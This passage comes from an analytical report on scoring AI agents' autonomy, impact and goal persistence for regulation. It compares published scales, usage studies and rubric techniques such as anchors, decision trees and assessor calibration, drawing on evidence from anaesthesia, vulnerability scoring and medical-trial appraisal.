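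Assessors can inspect code without running anything, which was the point of the method that Cihon and colleagues used. Feng and colleagues accept code inspection as a preliminary check, but object that code does not show how people and the agent actually interact. *Recursive Governance* (2026), a scheme for rating the risk of companies' AI agents, makes the same trade-off in a simpler form. Assessors count the tools on an agent's declared list, weighted by severity, and ignore how often the agent calls them. Two people who count the same list will get the same number, but a tool the agent has never used adds as much to the score as one of equal severity that it uses every hour.

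For its February 2026 study, Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls at random from the logs of its public API, which other companies use to build products on Claude. Claude scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A low autonomy score meant that the agent appeared to be following explicit human instructions, and a high score meant that it appeared to be operating independently. Anthropic averaged the scores over groups of similar calls. Calls that traded cryptocurrency for profit averaged 7.7 for autonomy and 2.2 for risk, while calls that fetched patients' medical records for a user averaged 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk.

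Claude had no fixed criteria for the ten levels. Anthropic relied on Claude's general judgement so that the scores could reflect considerations nobody had anticipated, and it treats the scores as a way to compare actions with one another. This is sensible for a survey of usage, but a legal cut-off at, say, 6 would need scores with an absolute meaning, which these lack.

Anthropic did check Claude's labels for whether a human was involved in a call by hand. Claude was nearly always right when it reported that no human was involved, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. One source of confusion is that a log can contain a person's words, such as a message that the agent is moderating, when nobody is steering the agent. Anthropic therefore treats its figures for human involvement as upper bounds. In the main text of the study, it gives no comparable result for the 1-to-10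 scores and mentions only that it validated Claude's classifications against internal data where possible. An assessor who relied on the involvement labels to score directness of impact would think some agents were more closely supervised than they are. Other errors can make an agent's impact look more direct than it is, because a customer's staff may review the agent's work in their own systems, where Anthropic cannot see it, and some of the trades may have been simulations.

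These logs also cannot show persistence, because Anthropic cannot reliably link separate API calls into sessions, as it can for Claude Code, its own product. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, in which a classifier listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions (what to do and what counts as done) and about 20 per cent of the execution decisions (which files to change and which commands to run). This is close to a direct measurement of underspecification, since it shows how much of the "how" people leave to the agent. Anthropic describes checking its classifiers against automatic records and against a strong reference model, which gave the same answer in the majority of sessions. Majority agreement is a low standard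 for a legal score, and comparison with another model does not replace comparison with a second human assessor.

Test runs can provide evidence that existing logs lack. Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation", in which the agent works on a set of tasks with a user available to help. In the first round the user gives no help, and an agent that reaches a chosen success rate gets level 5. If it falls short, the user approves or rejects actions in the next round, then gives advice in the one after, and so on until the agent reaches that rate. The kind of help it needed determines its level. This could take five rounds per agent, although testers may start at the level they expect.

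The procedure has two flaws for regulatory purposes. The level depends on the success rate that the testers choose, so a laboratory that requires 95 per cent may assign a lower level than one that requires 80. The procedure also mixes autonomy with competence. An invoice agent that pays wrong invoices without asking anyone would fail the unassisted round and receive a lower level than a careful agent with the same freedom, so a regulator relying on these levels would reward its mistakes.

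### When the file does not settle the question

Some criteria will remain open even when the file is good, and assessors need one way of recording that. Staufer and colleagues used "None" for a confirmed absence, "None found" for missing information, "Not applicable", and "UNSURE". However, they define "None found" slightly differently in two places. In the description of their method, it means that they found no public information, but in the instructions for filling in the entries, it is for cases where the person is confident that no information exists, and "UNSURE" is for information that might exist somewhere. After the same unsuccessful search, one assessor could write "None found" and another "UNSURE".

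A regulator could require an assessor who cannot settle a criterion from the file to mark it "cannot be determined", name the missing item and ask the developer for it. If the item does not arrive by a deadline, the system would get the highest level that the rest of the file allows. Giving it the lowest level would let a developer escape duties by publishing nothing. The rule would disadvantage small and open-source projects, some of which would score high only because nobody had written things down. The request would also need legal force, since only 23 per cent of the companies that Staufer and colleagues invited to correct their draft entries had responded in any way by publication.

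### Underspecification

Under Chan and colleagues' definition, the score depends on how concrete an agent's instructions are, which careful assessors will judge differently. Published scales do little to resolve these differences. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention underspecified objectives only at level 5, the top of their goal complexity scale, alongside the ability to generate new goals without limit. Staufer and colleagues require agents to handle underspecified instructions for inclusion in the Index. An assessor trained on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale would therefore treat as exceptional an ability that one trained on the Index's criteria would expect of every agent.

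One observable replacement is whether the agent chooses its own tools, which the Index also requires. Assessors can check this in the code or settings, so they should mostly agree. But the indicator doesn't distinguish an agent that chooses between two search engines from one that chooses between paying a bill and disputing it.

Another criterion is who makes the plan and what the user can do to it. Feng and colleagues illustrate their five levels with one request, for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At level 1 the user is an operator who breaks the work down and asks for help with pieces of it, such as a summary of one report. At level 2 the user is a collaborator who edits the agent's draft plan directly, shares the tasks with the agent, and can take over at any time. At level 3 the user is a consultant who can comment on the plan and ask for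 changes, but may be unable to take control. At level 4 the user is an approver who is only shown the plan, and the agent contacts the user when it needs a password or a sign-off. At level 5 the user is an observer who can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

An assessor can open the product and see whether the plan has an edit button, a comment box or neither, which is much easier than judging how concrete an instruction is. But this check doesn't show whether people use the controls. A product with an edit button would be rated level 2 even if nobody pressed the button and nobody was collaborating.

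The share of execution decisions, counted from logs as Anthropic did, comes closer to measuring the property itself. But assessors have to decide what counts as a meaningful decision, and two assessors with the same log may count different numbers of them. The result also depends on who the users are. In typical sessions with people whom Claude rated as experts at the task, each prompt set off about 12 actions, compared with about five for novices, so the same product would look more independent when experts use it.

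Assessors could also count how often an agent asks the user questions. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) includes a five-point scale on which a language model scores autonomy from the record of a task. Unnecessary steering by the user lowers the score, but an agent is not marked down for asking about essential information that it could not have known. The scoring model may also receive a list of the information that the user held back, which should leave much less room for opinion about what was essential. Real deployments have no such list. The lowest point on the scale is "Did Not Complete", so here too an agent's failure can be mistaken for a lack of autonomy.

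### Directness of impact

Suppose one shopping agent asks its user to approve every click and another works alone until the end, when it shows the user the amount and the recipient and asks whether to pay. Under the definition, one assessor could count approvals and call the first agent far more closely supervised, while another could look only at the payment and score the two the same, since both need the user's approval to pay.

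The criterion could be whether a person approved the individual consequential action before it took effect. The two shopping agents would then get the same score, and assessors could check one record instead of relying on a general impression of supervision. However, the score would not reflect that the user who approves every click could have stopped the purchase at the third step. The regulator would also have to list the consequential actions. Feng and colleagues note that an agent may find it difficult to determine which actions are consequential, and it is no easier for an assessor given only the word "consequential".

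Approval is also just one way of supervising. In Anthropic's data, experienced Claude Code users approved more actions automatically than newcomers, but they also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9 per cent of turns against 5 per cent. An approval criterion would treat their sessions as unsupervised. Anthropic argues on these grounds against rules that make people approve every action (it sells the product, so it has an interest in the answer). *Recursive Governance* has a scale with room for the cases in between:

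1. A person explicitly approves every action.
2. Actions go ahead after a set time unless a person intervenes.
3. A person reviews the collected action logs every day.
4. The agent passes exceptions to a person, and nobody reviews routine actions.
5. Nobody reviews individual actions.

There is little room to dispute that the invoice agent is at level 4, and most scales don't place systems this clearly. All five levels describe procedures that assessors can look up in a company's records, although assessors can't tell from those records whether anyone reads the daily log.

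The five user roles are less suited to this property than they appear. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the initial request, which can be another AI system. An agent whose payments a second AI approves would be at level 4, where the user is an approver, although no human is involved. The invoice agent's user is unclear, because nobody requests each payment and an email from a supplier triggers the agent.

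For the environment, the Index requires write access to a computer, meaning that the agent can change things as well as read them. This is a fact about access rights, so agreement should be high, but an agent that can save notes in one folder meets the requirement just as one that can move money does. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel make finer distinctions by combining how much an agent can change with the kind of environment it acts in, which may be simulated, mediated (it affects the world only through human intermediaries) or physical (it handles tangible objects without human mediation). Few assessors would dispute their ratings of E.1 for AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, and E.4 for a Waymo self-driving car.

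A bank transfer is neither mediated nor physical, since no person acts as an intermediary and nothing tangible moves. An assessor who classifies it as mediated, with limited impact, arrives at E.2. Another who classifies it as physical because the effect is real and direct, and who judges the impact substantial, arrives at E.4. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call these levels heuristics that need refinement. For agents that act through software, the obvious first step is to add a category for direct, non-physical effects.

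Their autonomy levels divide assessors in the same way. At A.3, a system performs most tasks independently but relies on people for critical determinations. At A.4, it performs all tasks independently in certain circumstances, with human oversight in the others. An assessor could score the invoice agent A.3 by treating a large invoice as a critical determination, or A.4 by treating "under 1,000 euros" as a circumstance in which the agent works independently.

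### Goal persistence

Chan and colleagues use "as if" in their definition of goal-directedness, which lets assessors attribute different objectives to the invoice agent. When the agent stops after 80 of 300 invoices, one assessor sees an agent that has given up on clearing the inbox, and another sees one that has consistently avoided doubtful payments. Taking the objective from the operator's written instructions settles the dispute, but assessors then ignore any unwritten objective, including one the agent has drifted into.

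Assessors can also disagree about a system's level of goal complexity. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define GC.3 as the level at which an agent can break a complex goal into subgoals. They place ChatGPT-3.5 there because it responds sensibly to complicated requests, but add that it lacks the reasoning to split a request into subtasks when the goal is complex enough. A second assessor could read the same explanation and choose GC.2, a single goal pursued through a longer sequence of actions.

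The Index's cut-off of three autonomous tool calls is easy to count, but it doesn't cover what happens when the second call fails, and two testers won't agree on a borderline agent until "reliably capable" is given a number. Elapsed time is also easy to read from a log and is more closely related to persistence. The 99.9th percentile length of Claude Code's turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. But Anthropic points out that a more capable model may do the same work faster, and that helper agents working in parallel also shorten turns. If persistence were scored by elapsed time, speeding up a product could therefore lower its score.

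Presgraves's Idle-Gap Test replaces judgement with an experiment. An idle period is a stretch with no active user and no task under way. An idle gap is the part of that period in which no schedule fires and nothing happens in the environment. The assessor removes every trigger and watches. A system that does nothing in the gap gets at most level 3 for its idle behaviour, however sophisticated its work on tasks is. It scores 2 if it acts only on a schedule and 3 if it responds to outside events in a way that fits the context. Presgraves scored three task agents (Claude Code, Manus and Hermes), which averaged between 2.3 and 2.4 in use and between 0.6 and 1.9 when idle. He traced everything they did while idle to schedules.

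Two assessors who run this test should see the same thing if the rubric also tells them how long to watch, though they may still disagree about what counts as a schedule. However, the test measures whether a system starts things unasked, not whether it persists toward a goal. An agent that struggled for a month with one assigned task would become inactive once the task was over, and the test would cap its idle score at 3. Presgraves acknowledges that he has no equally strict test for a system at work, which is when persistence would show.

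A closer indicator would come from a test that blocks an assigned task, for example by having a supplier not reply, and records what the agent does next and for how long. Such a test takes more work than counting tool calls, and its result holds only for the kinds of obstacle the tester thought of.

### Scoring the invoice agent twice

Suppose two assessors score the invoice agent from 0 ("none") to 3 ("high"), using only the short definitions of the three properties. Assessor A notices the fixed sequence of reading, matching and paying, the two-week wait for a supplier's answer, and the small payments that nobody approves. Assessor B notices the judgement needed to handle a messy email, the 220 invoices left undone, and the accounts department's control over most of the money.

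They then score it again under tighter wording, which might look like this:

- **Underspecification.** 0: the operator has fixed every step and how to carry it out. 1: the operator has fixed the order of the steps, and the agent decides how to carry them out. 2: the agent chooses which tool to use next. 3: the agent receives only a goal and also decides when it has reached it.
- **Goal persistence.** When something outside its control blocks an assigned task, the agent 0: drops the task; 1: tries again in the same run; 2: takes the task up again after a day or more, with no new instruction from its operator; 3: does so and also tries a different route.
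- **Directness of impact.** The most serious kind of action that the agent completes without a person approving that particular action is 0: producing text for its user; 1: a change that the operator's staff can undo; 2: an effect on outsiders, or one that nobody can undo, within a limit set in advance; 3: the same without a limit.

| Property | Assessor A, short definition | Assessor B, short definition | Both, tighter wording |
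|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Goal persistence | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Directness of impact | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The agreement in the last column is an illustration, and real assessors might still disagree. It also depends on the earlier decisions about object and evidence. The 1 for underspecification depends on both assessors having seen the code, and on the code making the agent hold a mismatched invoice and write to the supplier. If they had only a brochure advertising "intelligent handling of exceptions", they could not tell a 1 from a 2 or a 3, and the score would be 3 under the rule for missing evidence. The 2 for directness applies only to this company's agent. If the product lets customers remove the limit for unapproved payments or set it as high as they like, the most capable configuration scores 3.

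The tighter wording also has drawbacks that better evidence would not remove. An agent that makes eighty unapproved payments of 900 euros in a day, 72,000 euros in total, still gets a 2, the same score as one that makes a single payment of 50 euros. A supplier could avoid human approval of a 5,000-euro invoice by splitting it into six. For goal persistence, the wording leaves out how much of its work the agent finishes, because the assessors had disagreed about that. An agent that stops after 80 of 300 invoices therefore gets the same score as one that works through the night to pay all 300, and a regulator who worries about agents that do not stop would want the two to score differently.

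## Anchoring examples and decision trees

Even with the tighter wording for the invoice agent, each assessor has to match a whole system to one sentence. Rubric writers commonly use anchors and decision trees to leave less of this match to individual judgment. An anchor is a described example that defines a score level, and the assessor picks the level whose example the new system most resembles. A decision tree is a fixed sequence of narrow questions whose answers determine the score, so the assessor never picks a level directly.

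Anchoring examples help assessors agree on the borders between levels. Two assessors who both understand "limited" and "substantial" impact may still put the border in different places, and an example on each side of it leaves them less room to differ. A decision tree helps when assessors weigh the same facts differently. The two assessors of the invoice agent, for example, gave different weight to its small unsupervised payments. If the tree's first question is whether any payment leaves the bank without approval, both assessors have to count the small payments.

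Nobody appears to have compared scores for AI agents with and without anchoring examples or decision trees. The evidence comes from anaesthesia, software security and the appraisal of clinical trials.

### What examples did for anaesthetists

Before surgery, anaesthetists rate each patient's physical status on a scale from the American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA). Class II means mild systemic disease, class III severe systemic disease, and class IV severe disease that constantly threatens the patient's life. The original 1941 scale included some examples, but the version the ASA adopted in 1962 had none. Owens, Felts and Spitznagel (1978), in *ASA physical status classifications*, sent descriptions of ten hypothetical patients to 304 anaesthetists and found that on average respondents rated only 5.9 of the ten consistently. Age, obesity, anaemia and an earlier heart attack caused the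 disagreements.

In 2014 the ASA approved a new set of examples. A body mass index between 30 and 40 puts a patient in class II, and one of 40 or more in class III. A heart attack more than three months ago means class III, and a more recent one class IV. Hurwitz and colleagues (2017) tested the examples with an online questionnaire in which clinicians classified ten hypothetical patients, first using only the definitions and then with the examples. The average number of correct answers rose from 5.8 to 7.7 among clinicians with anaesthesia training and from 5.4 to 8.0 among those without it, so the untrained group no longer scored lower.

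The study design probably overstates how much the examples help. Everybody saw every patient twice, so part of the gain may come from the second look, and the investigators decided which answers were correct. Correct answers also don't guarantee agreement, since two clinicians who each get eight out of ten cases right may agree on as few as six. In *Improving agreement of ASA physical status class* (2020), Abouleish, Vinta and colleagues report that the cases people still got wrong tended to involve conditions the examples did not mention.

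Abouleish and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the questionnaire, then studied real patients at their own hospital in Texas. A pre-assessment clinic there assigns each patient a class, and an anaesthetist assigns one again on the day of surgery. In two months of 2013, when clinicians had only the definitions, the two classes matched for 74 per cent of 737 adults and 63 per cent of 216 children. The team read the records of patients whose classes differed and listed the conditions that clinicians had judged differently. They wrote local examples for conditions missing from the ASA's list and taught the whole set to the staff. In the same two months of 2016, the classes matched for 91 per cent of 795 adults and 84 per cent of 239 children. Weighted kappa for adults rose from 0.62 to 0.86.

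That is a large improvement, but there was no comparison hospital, and the national examples, the local examples and the teaching were all introduced between the two measurements. The anaesthetist on the day also uses the clinic's assessment, so the second score is not independent of the first.

*Impact of the Addition of Examples to the American Society of Anesthesiologists* (Fielding-Singh, Willingham and colleagues, 2020) examined patients who had one of four conditions for which the ASA's published examples set a minimum class. Between 4.8 and 38.7 per cent of these patients got a class below the minimum, and the introduction of the examples made no significant difference. The study measured errors, not agreement, so it does not contradict the Texas result outright. The most likely explanation is that anchors do little for assessors who merely have access to them, and a good deal more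 when someone bases them on actual disputes and teaches assessors to use them.

### What happened when analysts followed a tree

Security teams face more software vulnerabilities than they can fix, and many rank them by CVSS, a severity score from 0 to 10. *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response* (Spring, Hatleback and colleagues, 2019) proposed a decision tree called SSVC instead. The analyst answers a few questions about a flaw, such as whether attackers are already using it, and the answers lead to one of four recommendations: defer, fix on schedule, fix out of cycle, or fix immediately. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has its own version for the federal government, and SSVC is spreading among governments and large companies, according to *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues, 2026).

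CERT/CC, the security coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University that develops SSVC, tested agreement before releasing version 1, which is unusual. Its *Evaluation of the Draft Trees* reports the pilot in full. Six analysts, five of whom had helped write the method, judged nine vulnerabilities in products ranging from an insulin pump to a small firm's website software. They judged each vulnerability twice, once as the software's supplier and once as an organisation that runs it. All six worked from the same information sheet, because in informal trials many disagreements about the result had turned out to be disagreements about the scenario. They answered alone, then met to discuss their differences and could amend their answers. CERT/CC calculated Fleiss' kappa after that meeting.

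| What the analysts judged | Number of options | Fleiss' kappa | Widest gap between two analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitation (are attackers using the flaw?) | 3 | 0.81 | 1 step of 2 |
| Technical impact | 2 | 0.68 | 1 of 1 |
| Exposure of the system | 3 | 0.48 | 1 of 2 |
| Value of the product to its supplier | 2 | 0.26 | 1 of 1 |
| Impact on the organisation's mission | 5 | 0.15 | 2 of 4 |
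| Impact on safety | 5 | 0.12 | 2 of 4 |
| Final recommendation, as supplier | 4 | 0.23 | 1 of 3 |
| Final recommendation, as user | 4 | 0.30 | 2 of 3 |

CERT/CC warns against comparing kappas for questions with different numbers of options. Fleiss' kappa also treats "none" against "catastrophic" as no worse a disagreement than "none" against "minor", which makes agreement on the two five-option questions look worse than it was. Even so, the analysts clearly agreed about exploitation, which the information sheet more or less stated, and agreed poorly about how much harm would follow. Agreement on the final recommendations was about as poor as on the weaker questions.

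Other people might well have agreed less, because five of the six had written the descriptions they were testing. The outsider exposed two places that depended on an understanding the other five had never written down. CERT/CC made about ten changes afterwards. It dropped the question about the product's value to its supplier, added advice on gathering evidence about safety and mission, and moved exploitation to the top of the tree because analysts can verify it. The pilot identified which questions failed, but CERT/CC did not repeat it to check whether the changes worked.

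Researchers have tested a more elaborate set of questions in medicine, and the results were no better. Cochrane, a network that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, has its reviewers judge how far flaws in a trial may have biased the result. Their current tool, RoB 2, has 22 "signalling" questions in five domains, such as how the trial assigned patients to treatments and how it handled missing data. Algorithms convert the answers into a rating of low risk, some concerns or high risk for each domain and overall. *Assessment of Risk of Bias in Randomized Trials Using RoB 2* lists greater reliability as one aim of the redesign.

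Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues (2020), in *The revised Cochrane risk of bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)*, had four people independently apply RoB 2 to the main outcome of a random sample of trials. *The composite quality score* reports that Fleiss' kappa for the overall judgement was 0.16 (confidence interval 0.08 to 0.24). Agreement on the separate domains ranged from slight to moderate.

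RoB 2 may still be an improvement on its predecessor, which had fewer guiding questions. *Poor Reliability between Cochrane Reviewers and Blinded External Reviewers* compared Cochrane's published ratings of 109 physiotherapy trials, made with the older tool, with those of two outside reviewers. Kappa for the overall rating was 0.02. The trials and assessors were different, so the gap between 0.02 and 0.16 is weak evidence of improvement. The differences between items within the older tool are more useful. Kappa was 0.62 for whether the trial had generated its random sequence properly, which a reader can usually look up, and −0.04 for the catch-all category "other bias".

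Later studies of RoB 2 have found widely varying agreement. *Human Versus Artificial Intelligence* cites kappas from 0.19 to 0.63 across Cochrane reviews. It also cites a separate estimate that assessing one study takes almost six hours of staff time. In a later test by Minozzi and other colleagues, agreement reached 0.42 after the assessors had written their own instructions for the review.

### Why a tree may not help

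Dividing a judgement into questions may just move the judgement into one of the branches. CERT/CC has drafted questions for AI agents as part of AIVSS, a framework for ranking vulnerabilities in AI systems. One of them, *Autonomy*, is close to directness of impact. An agent is "gated" if it cannot act without human approval, "scoped" if it can act independently but only within tight bounds, and "free-running" if it can act in live systems with no human in the loop. The invoice agent pays suppliers by itself up to 1,000 euros, which is a tight bound, but the payments go through a real bank with nobody in the loop. It is therefore both scoped and free-running, and an assessor who must choose one has to fall back on a general impression.

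Yes-or-no tests can have the same problem. For environmental agency, Presgraves requires a level 4 system to monitor its environment proactively and act on it without task prompts. He gives Claude Code a 4 while it is working for a user, citing its independent handling of files, code and sub-agents. A second assessor could interpret "without task prompts" differently, object that the user's task prompted all of this, and stop at level 3, where a system selects tools to suit a given task.

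The order of the questions in a decision tree also matters. When an early answer ends the assessment, two people who differ on it can reach very different results, even if their views on everything else are similar. On a plain scale, most disagreements are small. In the Texas hospital, for example, nearly all the mismatched classes were one step apart. In the SSVC pilot, by contrast, two analysts playing the user's role could end up two steps apart on a scale with only three steps between "defer" and "fix immediately".

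Each extra question also gives assessors another chance to disagree, as with the five attributes of the AutoGen applications. Even if two assessors agreed on each signalling question 95 per cent of the time, and their disagreements were independent, they would answer all 22 identically for only about one trial in three.

However, a table that combines ratings can give the same result despite small disagreements that would send assessors down different branches of a tree. In *AIVSS SSVC 0.1 draft* (2025), posted on GitHub by ahouseholder, the answers to twelve questions about an agent feed three intermediate ratings, because one table covering every combination of answers would need over half a million rows. CERT/CC's *AIVSS Agentic Impact Level* then classifies an agent as a "prime mover" if at least two ratings are at the top, a "copilot" if at least two are at the bottom and the other is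 not at the top, and a "specialist" otherwise. If two assessors differ by one step on one rating, the outcome changes in 21 of the 54 possible cases, and never by more than one level.

CERT/CC's draft recommends the table but also lets an assessor choose the level directly from its definition, so assessors using different routes could disagree. The definition of a copilot rules out any right to execute code, but the table has no such rule. An agent that runs code under close supervision in an isolated, well-logged setting could therefore be rated a copilot under the table and a specialist under the definitions. CERT/CC gives no agreement figures for either route, and the draft was still a work in progress in January 2026.

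CERT/CC advises keeping customised trees small and describes a way to find unnecessary questions. The designer randomly shuffles the answers to one question and checks how much the results change. If they hardly change, the question is reducing agreement and taking up assessors' time without any benefit, so the designer can remove it.

### Where anchors run out

Anchoring examples cover only the cases their writers thought of. When Abouleish and colleagues listed the conditions that led anaesthetists to assign different ASA classes to adults, the ASA's examples covered 9 of the 19 that came up repeatedly. For children, they covered almost none. Local examples filled most of the gaps, but left out advanced age and combinations of several mild diseases because the department's anaesthetists could not agree on how to classify them. Examples cannot settle cases on which assessors have no consensus,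 and regulators will have the same problem with agents that do many slightly risky things and no very risky one.

AI products also change faster than diseases do. One of Presgraves's examples of level 1, for systems that only react, is a standard chatbot that responds only when messaged. He says ChatGPT now also does research overnight, and he scores it at level 2 for its background work. "Responds only when messaged" still describes a level 1 system, but the word "chatbot" is now out of date, which is a reason to base anchors on behaviour and leave out product names.

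*Recursive Governance* has a published set of anchors for AI agents in banks. An impact score runs from 1 to 10, for the greatest harm that a wrong or manipulated output could do, and three of the ten levels have an example:

- 1: the agent only looks up information, and no action follows from it.
- 5: the agent makes recommendations to a person who has the authority to take consequential decisions.
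- 10: the agent can write directly to a trading or credit-decision system, and no person confirms what it does.

Nobody has tested whether two people would give the same scores with these anchors. The 17 agents in the study are simulated, and their scores were already filled in. In a real bank, the business line that owns the agent would set the score, and it has a reason to prefer a low one. The chief risk officer would then countersign, which checks the score but doesn't provide a second assessment.

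The simulation does show that an agent's tier can depend on how its impact is scored between the anchors. Fourteen of the 17 agents have impact scores that match none of the three anchors, such as 7 for an agent that values collateral. The tier depends on a risk score, which is 0.6 × impact × autonomy + 0.4 × a score for the agent's tools, where autonomy is the five-level scale of human review. Tier 1 starts at 28.5 and tier 2 at 15.2. The collateral agent gets 0.6 × 7 × 3 + 0.4 × 8 = 15.8, which is tier 2. With an impact score of 6, it would get 14.0 and drop to tier 3. Lowering impact by one point would move four of the 17 agents down a tier. One of them, an agent that reports on the bank's capital, would leave tier 1, and the minimum number of reasoning records that the bank has to collect from it before approval would fall from 500 to 200.

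The invoice agent falls in the same gap. It does more than recommend, and it writes to a payment system but not to a trading or credit one, so 6, 7, 8 and 9 are all defensible. The disagreement would do no harm here because, with autonomy at level 4, two read-only internal tools and one payment tool, the agent's risk score ranges from 16.8 to 24.0, all within tier 2.

### Anchors and a tree for directness of impact

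The following anchors use the same four levels as the tighter wording for directness of impact. The examples are invented.

| Level | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | An assistant drafts contract clauses, and a lawyer copies the ones she wants into the contract. | Nothing changes until a person acts. |
| 1 | An agent files incoming documents in the company's folders without asking, and staff can restore any earlier version. | Nobody approves the changes, but staff can reverse them. |
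| 2 | An agent refunds customers up to 50 euros each without approval, and the payment system stops it at 2,000 euros a day. | Money reaches outsiders without approval, within limits on each refund and on the total. |
| 3 | An agent trades shares with the company's money. Nobody confirms the trades, and nothing caps them. | The effects on outsiders have no limit. |

The invoice agent looks most like the refund agent, since it makes small payments below a fixed amount. But like the trading agent, it has no daily limit. An assessor who goes by the limit on each payment gives it a 2, and one who goes by the missing daily limit gives it a 3. The regulator could turn the dispute into another anchor, as the Texas anaesthetists did, by specifying that an agent that pays staff expenses under 200 euros each, without approval or a daily cap, is at level 3. Both assessors would then probably choose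 3. The next agent that falls between two examples will need its own anchor.

A tree with four questions can settle the matter without an example:

| Question | If no | If yes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the agent complete any action, beyond answering its user, without a person approving that particular action first? | Level 0 | Go to 2 |
| 2. Does any such action affect somebody outside the company, or leave a result that the company's staff cannot undo? | Level 1 | Go to 3 |
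| 3. Does a control that the agent cannot change limit the size of each of these actions? | Level 3 | Go to 4 |
| 4. Does a control of the same kind limit their total per day? | Level 3 | Level 2 |

For the invoice agent, the answer to question 1 is yes because it pays invoices under 1,000 euros by itself, and the answer to question 2 is yes because the suppliers are outsiders. The answer to question 3 is yes if the bank or the payment software enforces the 1,000-euro limit, and no if the limit exists only in the agent's written instructions. Two assessors could easily disagree on question 3, but both would place this agent at level 3 because the answer to question 4 is no.

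This is one level higher than the agent scored under the tighter wording, which ignored the daily total. The company could return the agent to level 2 by setting a daily cap in its payment system. This would be easy to do and would also reduce the harm the agent could cause.

Like other decision trees, this one can turn a disagreement over one word into a large difference in scores. Suppose the company changes its procedure so that an accountant approves small payments in batches of forty. One assessor decides that the accountant has approved each payment, answers no to question 1, and gives the agent a 0. Another decides that the accountant has only approved a list, continues to question 4, and gives the agent a 3. Their scores are at opposite ends of the scale because they interpreted the word "particular" differently. The rubric could count an approval only if the person saw the amount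 and recipient of each payment. Assessors can check this on the approval screen, although they can't tell from it whether the accountant read the details.

If the company also sets the daily cap, an assessor who is thinking of payments answers yes to questions 3 and 4 and gives a 2. But the agent also emails suppliers about mismatched invoices without asking anybody, and nothing limits those emails. An assessor who counts them as actions that affect outsiders answers no to question 3 and gives a 3. Here too the regulator needs a list of the actions that count, such as payments, contracts, deletions and messages to the public. Anchors are useful again here, attached to a single question, with one example of a message that counts and one of a message that doesn't.

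Assessors should also answer all four questions for every agent, even when the answer to question 1 determines the score. In the SSVC pilot, analysts who took different paths had answered different questions, which made it harder to measure agreement on each one. If both assessors record all four answers, a regulator can see that they differed only about the batch approvals and can fix that one definition.

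## Training assessors and running calibration sessions

Two assessors who read the word "particular" differently can give the same agent a 0 and a 3. Calibration sessions are meant to reveal such differences on practice agents, before they come up in a legal dispute. Assessors score the same cases independently, compare the results and agree on how to read the rubric. They usually need some training first, and the best-studied kind comes from research on job performance ratings.

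### Teaching assessors a common standard

Frame-of-reference training gives assessors a shared picture of what each score level looks like. Personnel psychologists proposed it in the early 1980s as an alternative to warning assessors about typical mistakes, such as leniency. The trainer reads out the definition of each quality and the anchors for its levels, then describes behaviour that deserves a high, average or low score. The assessors watch a recording of somebody at work and score the person's performance. The trainer writes their scores on a board for the group to discuss, then reveals the score that experts agreed on and explains it. A session can take as little as 45 minutes.

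Woehr and Huffcutt (1994), in *Rater training for performance appraisal*, pooled earlier studies of frame-of-reference training and three other kinds of training. Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012), in *Rater training revisited*, repeated the analysis with more than four times as many studies. They confirmed that frame-of-reference training makes scores more accurate, meaning closer to experts' scores, but the gain depended on how researchers measured accuracy. One of the measures that improved most was Borman's differential accuracy, which is based on the correlation between an assessor's scores and the experts' scores across a set of employees.

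A trainee's scores can correlate perfectly with the experts' scores and still be too high or too low by a constant amount, which matters when the law sets a cut-off. Suppose the experts score four agents 0, 1, 1 and 2, and a trainee scores them 1, 2, 2 and 3. The correlation is perfect, but if extra duties begin at level 2, the trainee puts three agents in the upper tier and the experts put only one there. This error would be acceptable to a manager who only wants to know which employees are best, but not to a regulator.

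The training seems to work by changing assessors' idea of good and bad performance. *Evaluating Frame-of-Reference Rater Training Effectiveness Using Performance Schema Accuracy* (Gorman and Rentsch, 2009) found that trained assessors' idea was closer to the reference than that of untrained assessors, and that assessors with a closer idea also scored more accurately. *Rater training* (McCusker and Hauenstein, 2017) tested the parts of the training separately. Repeated practice scoring improved accuracy, and feedback increased the gain. The explanatory content made assessors agree more with one another but did not make them more accurate. Training that keeps the explanation but drops the practice might therefore lead assessors to agree on inaccurate scores.

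In *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*, Maniar randomly assigned 47 surgeons to frame-of-reference training or no training and had them score trainees' suturing and knot tying. The training had no significant effect, although a trial of that size could miss a modest one.

### The session, step by step

In frame-of-reference training the experts' scores are fixed and the trainees learn to match them. A calibration session also allows for the possibility that the rubric is at fault. For AI agents it could run like this:

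1. A panel chooses practice agents, fixes an evidence file for each, and writes down a reference score with reasons.
2. Each assessor scores every agent alone and notes the evidence for each score.
3. The organiser shows everybody's scores at the same moment.
4. The assessors explain the scores on which they differ, and compare their reasons where they agree.
5. The panel revises the rubric and records which dispute led to each change.
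6. The assessors score new agents alone, and the organiser calculates agreement from those scores only.

Any step of training or calibration can go wrong. Most of these failures raise agreement, so an organiser who looks only at the agreement figure will miss them.

Reference scores depend on the judgment of the people who set them. *Trace2Eval* (Shi, Jie and colleagues, 2026) evaluates the software that coding agents write in response to real users' requests. Two assessors scored 56 pieces of software from 0 to 2 on eleven qualities. A third assessor read both sets of scores and reasons, inspected the software and set the reference score. For "feature richness", which covers useful additions the user did not request, the first two assessors' scores averaged 0.70 points below the reference. They agreed poorly with each other (kappa 0.29) and even less with the reference (0.12).

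The third assessor may have noticed features that the other two missed. The reference score may also reflect one person's idea of richness, which anyone who trained on it would then learn. An organiser can check by having two panels set reference scores separately. If the panels differ on a practice agent, that agent is still useful for discussion, but nobody should treat either score as the right answer.

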